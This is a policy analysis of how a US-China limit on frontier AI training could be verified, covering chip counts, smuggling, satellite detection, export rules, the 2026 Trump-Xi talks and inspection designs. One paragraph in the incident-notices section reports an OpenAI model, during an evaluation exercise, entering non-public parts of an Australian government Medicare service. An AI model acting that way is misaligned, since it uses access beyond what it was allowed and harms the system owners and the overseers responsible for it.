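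Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's H100. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, covers a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei is expected to install its new Ascend 950DT chip. Epoch AI's figures imply that 76,000 of these chips would add as much computing capacity as 37,000 H100s, so each has about 0.49 times the capacity of an H100. If developers could use the same share of the chip's rated speed as they do with an H100, 10,000 of them would need about 594 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

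The Huawei chips would also need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI expects the 76,000 chips to add 135 megawatts to the campus before cooling. At that rate, completing 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take about 16,000 chips and 29 megawatts. A secret programme using only Huawei chips would not appear in import records, but it would need a larger building and power supply, which satellites are more likely to find.

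### What satellites show

The Horinger campus shows what outsiders can learn about a large site that nobody is hiding. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating by June 2025, partly because its spinning cooling fans left coloured streaks in a satellite image. For other buildings, it looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. It also saw that one group of buildings lacked the heavy cooling that AI chips need. By August 2026, it estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of power for its servers and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

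To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI estimated power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, but it also needed company disclosures and information about which chips were available. For a building that had not yet opened, it used a local government announcement. No such disclosures or announcements would be published for a military site. An analyst might estimate the site's power supply fairly well and still be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of two or more, depending on who made the chips. Analysts also cannot tell from a satellite image whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

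Public data on less conspicuous sites are incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because its data cover only verified systems. It omits China from its chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could hide a site by putting it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water or disguising it as another kind of facility that uses a lot of power. They suggest that an AI agreement could borrow from START, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring. A ban on deliberate concealment would help even at exempt sites, because an army that covered its cooling plant would be breaking the agreement whatever was inside.

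### Electricity, customs and supplier records

An intelligence service could also look for an unexplained load on the power grid. Wasil and colleagues compare this to the way economists have used electricity data to question China's reported growth. The service would have to obtain the grid data by espionage unless China agreed to share them. A data centre built inside a power plant could draw electricity before it reached the grid, and one beside a smelter could be mistaken for part of the factory.

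Customs records can reveal chip shipments even when nobody has found the site they are going to. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. The figures don't show where in China the servers went.

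Records of individual shipments reveal much less. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a C4ADS search of trade records from 2022 to 2025, which found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia and India in a consistent pattern. American prosecutors valued the servers in a single case, involving employees of the manufacturer Supermicro, at $2.5 billion. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, and smugglers have good reason to omit the names.

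Chip makers know more than customs officers do, because they have their own sales records and can visit the buyer. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to be newer, faster models. Nobody has proved that they reached China. If they did, one organisation with all of them in one place could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four weeks.

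Visits can also mislead inspectors. The Supermicro defendants allegedly showed auditors substitute servers carrying labels taken from the real ones (Tom's Hardware, *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*).

Chips are sometimes detectable over the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on China Telecom's network through a monitoring tool that operators can leave open to outsiders. Lava couldn't tell where in the network the chips were. A military cluster with no outside connection would not appear in such a search.

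### Counting China's chips

Another approach is to estimate how many AI chips China has, subtract those at declared sites and ask where the rest are. The estimates below are in H100-equivalents unless stated otherwise.

| Estimate | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*: all computing available to China, including rented capacity abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
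| Epoch AI: chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported by Tom's Hardware: restricted Nvidia hardware in China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

The range in the first row spans 3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill about 100 halls like the illustrative one. Even a 1 per cent error in the central figure would be 28,000 chips, almost exactly enough to fill one such hall. Estimates of this kind are unlikely to become accurate enough to rule out a single hidden site. Another ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and also arrived at about 2.8 million, but its author describes that method as less precise and more dependent on guesswork.

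Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling, which leaves incomplete records. Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations that alleged the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then increased the result to account for undetected cases. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 per cent. Without the reductions, a detection rate of 10 per cent would imply 2.8 million smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 80 per cent would imply about 350,000.

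Epoch AI also made a second estimate from the Chinese side of the trade, multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each handles. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then blended the two estimates into a total that is fairly close to earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and by ChinaTalk. However, ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

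The SemiAnalysis figure is hard to compare with these because the firm hasn't explained how it converts chips into power. If the figure covers only the rated power of the chips, Tom's Hardware calculates that it equals about 2.1 million H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s. That would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure is also for a later date. If the figure includes servers and cooling, it equals only about 1.1 million H200s, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used for the illustrative hall.

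Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that the amounts in recent court cases come to less than half of one per cent. It also says that tens of millions of its processors are in use in approved countries. Half of one per cent of 20 million is 100,000 processors, enough to fill three illustrative frontier halls, though it may be a trivial share of Nvidia's sales.

**Domestic production.** Chips that China makes for itself don't pass through foreign customs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies (bare pieces of silicon) a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it used all its advanced production lines for them. But a die can't be used for large training runs until a factory packages it with fast memory, which China lacks. For this reason, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than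 4 per cent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

These two estimates are compatible because one counts the silicon that factories could make and the other counts the chips they can finish. The difference between them is a source of error for analysts. A secret stockpile of memory would let Huawei finish far more chips than expected, so memory shipments may be better to watch than silicon.

How well the domestic chips work in large numbers also matters. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If the claim is true, an army with enough Huawei chips could train a very large model without smuggled hardware.

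Chinese analysts would find it even harder to count American chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the American share is at least 14 million H100-equivalents, the illustrative hall is about 0.2 per cent of it. Beijing would therefore have good reason to doubt that its intelligence could detect an exempt Pentagon run.

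### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can also train a model on rented chips that have never been in China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million are available to rent commercially. The number that Chinese customers use is unknown. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude chips rented by Chinese customers, while ChinaTalk's total includes a rough estimate of them.

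The PLA would probably hesitate to put secret data on a foreign company's machines. But a Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia and then give it to the PLA in China, and satellites watching China would not detect the training run.

The US Commerce Department restricted this kind of rental in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days (by mid-February 2027) or face restrictions on future supplies. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand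 and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in American export controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. At the illustrative speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a customer who stayed below the threshold could not complete a frontier run. The hypothetical 20,000-chip hall in Malaysia would far exceed the threshold.

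A company can't avoid the rule just by splitting its rental between buildings, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers" that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers access through intermediaries. It applies even when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

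Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who their customers really are. Forty front companies that each rented 740 chips would together have more chips than the illustrative frontier hall. This would be illegal if they were working for one Chinese developer, but someone would have to discover the connection. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. A company could claim that exemption and use some of the chips to train a language model, and an outsider would struggle to detect this.

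The rule may still make estimates of China's computing power more accurate. Suppliers and data centres must now collect information about their customers' owners, and licence applications will give American officials some of the figures that ChinaTalk had to guess. China would not get similar information about American computing. The rule could also push some demand back into smuggling, where the records are worse.

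### People who know about the programme

A hidden cluster needs builders, electricians, chip technicians and AI researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Wasil and colleagues propose protecting and paying whistleblowers, citing an American financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Baker and colleagues say that how well such programmes work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

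Suppose 500 people know about an illegal run, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of telling a foreign government, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells in a given year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. With 50 people, it falls to 22 per cent. A military programme could be closer to 22 per cent even with a large staff, because it can choose people for their loyalty and keep most of them from learning what the chips are for. Under a civilian-only agreement, the staff of an exempt programme might see nothing to report, since their work would be legal.

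Intelligence services can try to recruit insiders, break into computer networks or intercept messages. Baker and colleagues consider these activities a possible way to check compliance without the other side's cooperation, and satellite images only a supplement. But other countries can't easily check a secret source. If Washington accused the PLA of a hidden run and refused to say how it knew, Beijing could deny it, and American allies would have to decide whom to believe.

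Several imperfect methods together can detect much more than one alone. If satellites, chip records and human sources each had a 60 per cent chance of revealing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. This figure assumes that the methods fail independently. But a government planning to cheat would choose a site that weakens all three, such as an underground hall full of Huawei chips and staffed by carefully chosen soldiers.

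### Smaller and scattered programmes

Spreading a training run over several sites makes each one harder to detect. Wasil and colleagues list this among the main limits of national technical means, and Baker and colleagues say verification must rule out both hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections" of chips. Each of the six 5,000-chip sites in the earlier example would draw about 7 megawatts, below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold for reliable detection by satellite.

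A government that cheated by splitting a training run across several sites would have difficulty connecting them. A 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 160 seconds to carry a trillion-parameter model. If the sites had to exchange that much data at every training step, their chips would spend most of their time waiting. Instead, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Exchanging these changes once an hour would take about 4 per cent of the time.

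The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing. If the arrangement wasted 30 per cent of the work, the six sites would need about 138 days to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run that takes 100 days in the illustrative hall. An intelligence service would have to look for regular bursts of encrypted traffic between sites with no obvious reason to exchange so much data.

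Improved training methods make small programmes more dangerous over time. After two years of progress at the rate cited by Scher and colleagues, a training run that once took 100 days on 29,000 chips could be done in the same time on about 3,200 chips, drawing 4.5 megawatts. A satellite search that could find the hall needed for the original run would probably miss the smaller one.

Newer chips also reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI's figures imply that an Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, but its rated power is only about 1.4 times that of one H100. On that basis, B200s could do the illustrative hall's work with about 23 megawatts instead of 40.

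After two years of an unrestricted race, the older capability might matter less because the leading companies would have moved well ahead. If an agreement held those companies back, a hidden programme that only reached the old frontier could be level with or ahead of them. Intelligence services would have to be able to detect smaller programmes every year, even if the written limit stayed the same.

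### The military complex in Beijing

A military complex in south-west Beijing shows how hard it can be to judge a particular site. It covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Webster in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council giving his personal opinion, suggests that the complex could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He accepts that it is probably a protected command centre.

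The site's size, tight security and signs of digging are observations, but the presence of a data centre there is conjecture. Webster argues that the site's military purpose would explain the secrecy, that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat, and that a single large campus is better for training than scattered sites. He says he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in a preliminary search, which he describes as non-specialist.

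Webster's argument from size is weak. He compares the complex with a planned Meta data centre campus of about 92 acres, but the comparison suggests that many Chinese bases have room for a data centre that large. He also says, correctly, that a government running a covert programme would hide the evidence. Finding nothing therefore can't count against his theory unless someone first specifies which signs of a data centre at the site the government could not hide.

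Electricity use is the best candidate for detecting a large training run outside the agreement. Webster describes training runs that need hundreds of thousands of chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would draw 420 megawatts, which would require high-voltage lines and a large substation, or a power plant on the site. Almost all of that power would become heat. If the heat were released into a lake and spread over one square kilometre, it would come to 420 watts per square metre. That is more than the average sunlight there over a year, so an infrared camera should be able to distinguish that lake from its neighbours. The chips would also be about a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country, so their absence from commercial data centres might be noticeable.

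A hall with 29,000 chips would be much easier to hide. It would need about a tenth of the power, and a command centre might explain much of that demand, since it also has servers, cooling plant and backup generators. An intelligence service would need more specific evidence to show that the complex contained such a hall, such as delivery records for thousands of AI chips or a source who had been inside. A reliable measurement of the electricity supply could count against the theory, because a complex that could draw no more than 11 megawatts could not complete 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s within a year.

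## What Beijing and Washington have said they would accept

Outsiders would need the host government's consent to learn things about a computing site that satellites and spies can't reveal. By December 2026, China and the United States had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had agreed to declare any sites or admit inspectors.

### The agreements of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. A day later, China published almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI" (*U.S.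 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts). China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*) but did not adopt it.

The AI terms are only a few lines long in either version. They don't mention declarations, inspections or any limit on training.

Trade officials have done much of the talking so far. China's commerce ministry says the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, has given the fullest American accounts of the talks. These officials can discuss how companies test their models, but they can't open PLA sites to inspection, because the Central Military Commission controls them. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to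 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent described a longer agenda in November, before he left for Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarizes the aims of the talks as sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up direct warnings of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he meant tests done before a developer releases a model, and that China's public summary did not list testing as a topic. Beijing had therefore not publicly confirmed the American expectation that the two sides would exchange test methods.

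Bessent has also named subjects for later talks, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). A government could discuss all of these without disclosing where it trains its models.

**The Shenzhen understanding.** On 20 November, the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, though his wording varied. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

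The difference between "any" and "major" matters when, for example, a commander orders an attack by 200 drones that then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies Bessent's last version because a human launched it, but fails the first because software decided whom to strike.

No published document from either government settles which version the leaders meant. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (2026) reports that the White House did not answer a request for comment on the agreement. Trump did speak that day of "joint guardrails". In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control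 the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this commitment in their published accounts.

The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armies give orders. Even a signed version would give nobody a reason to open a data hall to inspectors, because counting every chip inside would not show whether an officer has to approve a strike.

### China's official position

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It asked countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI, and opposed exclusive groups that keep others from developing it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a body for sharing technology and coordinating rules, not for checking compliance. A Chinese national standards committee has also published an AI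 Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025. The framework lists loss of control among the risks and gives advice to Chinese developers and users, but includes no role for foreign inspectors.

China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September when a journalist asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough, and added that China was willing to continue that dialogue (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

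None of this rules out inspections. China has received hundreds of visits from inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to which nearly every country belongs. Beijing would probably accept AI inspectors from a similar body more readily than American officials. An arrangement designed only by Washington and its allies would look like one of the exclusive groups that China opposes.

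Beijing's clearest recent statement on military AI came from Li Chijiang, an arms control official in the foreign ministry, at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña. According to the ministry's readout, quoted by Geopolitechs, Li said that countries should give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapon systems under human control. He called for tiered management of military AI and a central role for the UN. He said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces, stay out of an arms race and "maintain policy transparency".

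An inspectorate would need much more than transparency about policy, because a government can publish a white paper on military AI without saying where any of its computers are. The quoted readout doesn't explain why China declined to sign the summit's declaration.

China had also declined to endorse the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, though it endorsed the call to action from the first summit in this series, held in The Hague in 2023. The United States supported both texts, so its refusal in 2026 was the larger change.

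### Reasons given by Chinese commentators

Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, offered his own explanation of China's refusal, not the government's. According to Geopolitechs, Jin says Beijing finds terms such as "responsible use" too vague and fears that the rules would preserve the lead of countries that started early. He says China is catching up in military AI and wants room to continue. He also thinks the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules. Another reason, which he applies to both countries, is that nobody can easily verify what an army does with AI.

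Better inspection methods would help only with verification. If Beijing mainly fears being held in second place, a rule that others can enforce may worry it more than a vague one. However, a limit on the size of training runs might suit China better than Jin's argument suggests. The United States has far more chips, so it would reach a limit of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP more often, and Chinese developers could catch up to that level while American ones waited. A ban on weapons that only the leading country has tested would not give China that chance to catch up.

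Chinese scholars commented on the Shenzhen meeting in Global Times, a party newspaper that seldom prints open disagreement with official policy. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said working teams should now put the leaders' earlier understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, wanted Washington to take concrete steps to remove new sources of friction. One example in the article is the restrictions on rented chips that the U.S. Commerce Department issued three days before the leaders met. Two Chinese ministries objected to those restrictions.

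Neither scholar discussed inspections, but He's complaint suggests what China might ask for in return for accepting them. Bessent gave little sign that Washington would offer it. The Straits Times reported that he told CNBC the right chip restrictions would be in place and remote access had been curtailed.

### The American position

Trump has publicly rejected international regulation of AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would refuse any global mechanism to control AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). Two days later, hours before his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

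He has also sounded more open. According to China's readout of the September talks, he said the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports.

These remarks are compatible if Trump objects to an international body with power over American companies but would accept similar rules that each government applies to its own companies. Under such rules, Beijing would have to take Washington's word for what happens in an American data centre. An inspectorate with staff from many countries looks like the kind of mechanism Trump told the UN he would reject, but a two-country arrangement might not fall under that objection. Bessent has said that Washington wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the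 No. 2 AI powers". *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) connects his remark with the incident channel.

The two governments therefore disagree about how much checking there should be and who should do it. China prefers the UN, and the United States prefers direct dealings between governments. A bilateral agreement with inspectors from third countries is one possible compromise.

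A limit on training would be harder for this administration to accept than a visit. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI, and that keeping its laboratories at the frontier was its best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. On 30 September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. Frudd notes two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in such systems, but Congress had not passed either.

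### American sites under the same rules

Chinese negotiators could ask the same questions about American AI companies that Washington asks about Alibaba. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. These contracts count as purchases on the scale of ties used earlier. Their combined ceiling of $800 million exceeds the $535.5 million total of the PLA's published AI contracts over two years. The comparison is rough, because actual spending may fall below the ceiling and the Chinese figure excludes secret contracts. Still, the public evidence for calling OpenAI a military supplier is at least as good as the evidence for calling DeepSeek one.

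These contracts don't show that soldiers use the companies' training clusters. The Pentagon also buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a December 2022 arrangement worth up to $9 billion, which covers work at every classification level. The Pentagon's security rules keep classified work off the machines that serve ordinary customers.

Foreign inspectors should therefore rarely find a rack closed to them for military reasons in an ordinary American commercial hall. Removing military customers from declared halls, as some researchers propose, would require less change in the United States than in China. But the same companies can run both commercial and classified halls, and an engineer could copy a model from an inspected site to a classified one. Chinese inspectors would then lose track of it, just as American inspectors would if the PLA took a copy of Qwen.

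Reciprocal inspection would expose commercial secrets as well as military work. An inspector who checked a training run could see how a company connects its chips, cools them and protects its models from theft. If the check included recomputing part of the run, an American company would have to bring its code into a building that Chinese officials also trusted. American companies have the strongest models, so they would expect to lose more from a leak than their Chinese competitors would.

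The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments reject individual inspectors in advance. Washington and Beijing could reject all of each other's nationals, leaving inspections to people from countries that both accept. That would reduce the risk of spying, though third-country inspectors can pass on secrets too.

Beijing could also cite American law as an argument for keeping inspectors away from the PLA's server racks. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the President to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention has no such exception for challenge inspections, though no President has yet faced one. American negotiators who wanted China to give up a similar veto over inspections of AI sites would first have to persuade Congress to give up the American one.

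Even the number of visits would be hard for the two governments to agree on. If the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents of AI computing and China has about 2 million, and every hall holds 30,000, the United States would have 467 halls and China 67. These figures are only illustrative, because real halls vary greatly in size.

| Rule | American halls visited each year | Chinese halls visited each year |
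|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 10 of 467 (2%) | 10 of 67 (15%) |
| Equal shares | 47 of 467 (10%) | 7 of 67 (10%) |

With equal numbers of visits, Beijing would learn much less about American compliance than Washington would about Chinese compliance. If each country had misdescribed five halls, ten random visits would have a 57 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them in China, but only a 10 per cent chance in the United States. Inspecting the same share of halls in each country would be fairer to Beijing, but American companies would host nearly seven times as many visits, which senators would probably question.

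### First steps that avoid the military question

Some cooperation could start without involving either military. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder them. The incident channel and the exchange of test methods would both fit that description. A third possibility, which neither government has proposed, is a voluntary visit to one commercial site in each country.

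**Incident notices.** The published terms for the channel don't specify who will staff it, what counts as an incident or how the other side should respond to a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed individual records. It isn't clear that Washington would have to tell Beijing about an intrusion in Australia. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, an early call might have kept Chinese officials from treating the intrusion as an American operation.

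A working channel would show how quickly each government can learn what has happened inside its own companies and get permission to tell a foreign power. Declaring computing sites requires the same two abilities. In China, an official would need clear authority under the secrecy laws to send even a short notice, so the first real message would be a useful test of whether that authority exists.

Silence on the channel could mean that nothing had happened or that someone had hidden it. An army would be especially unlikely to report that its own AI training run had gone wrong. The channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular test messages would show whether anyone answers in ordinary weeks, but not whether they would answer in a crisis.

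The two governments could exchange test procedures, such as those for measuring how well a model carries out a cyberattack, and each could run both governments' procedures on the same model. Chinese open-weight models suit this well because no company has to hand over a secret model.

Suppose each side asks the model the same 200 questions, and one laboratory reports 60 per cent correct and the other 70. If the two results are treated as independent samples, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 20, so the testers would have to look for a difference in method, such as how many attempts each allowed or how each marked a partly correct answer. Once they had found it, both governments could mean the same thing by calling a model dangerous.

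An agreement could then add a rule based on what models can do, which would remain useful as better training methods reduced the computing needed. But no one can tell from test scores where a developer trained a model or how many chips it used. A government could also submit an ordinary model and withhold a stronger one. Tests of what models know about biological weapons would be a poor place to begin, because the questions themselves may reveal dangerous knowledge.

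Each government would choose one large commercial data hall with no known military customers and invite a team from the other side for a voluntary visit. The visitors could count a sample of chips, measure the power supply and watch the operator recompute part of a training run. They would learn how long these jobs take and whether the methods work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. The hosts would learn what their companies object to. Before the visits, both governments would have to promise that nobody would use the chips' serial numbers for sanctions.

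The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, to compare methods for checking the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty that neither country had yet ratified. In 1990 the two countries signed a protocol with new verification rules, and the treaty came into force later that year.

Those scientists worked at military test sites, on the explosions that the treaty limited. A visit to a commercial AI hall would be an easier case, and the host would have chosen the hall and perhaps prepared it for months. A good result would not be evidence about undeclared sites or about how the PLA or the Pentagon would treat an inspector.

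The visit could include practice for the harder case of military racks. The host might mark 30 racks as closed, holding nothing more secret than a bank's records, and let the visitors try to work out how many chips they hold by opening five and measuring the supply cable. British and Norwegian teams did something similar in 2009, when they rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. A reliable count would give negotiators a tested procedure to propose to the two militaries, though either could still refuse it. If the inspectors couldn't get one, they would have no reason to expect a reliable count from an army's racks.
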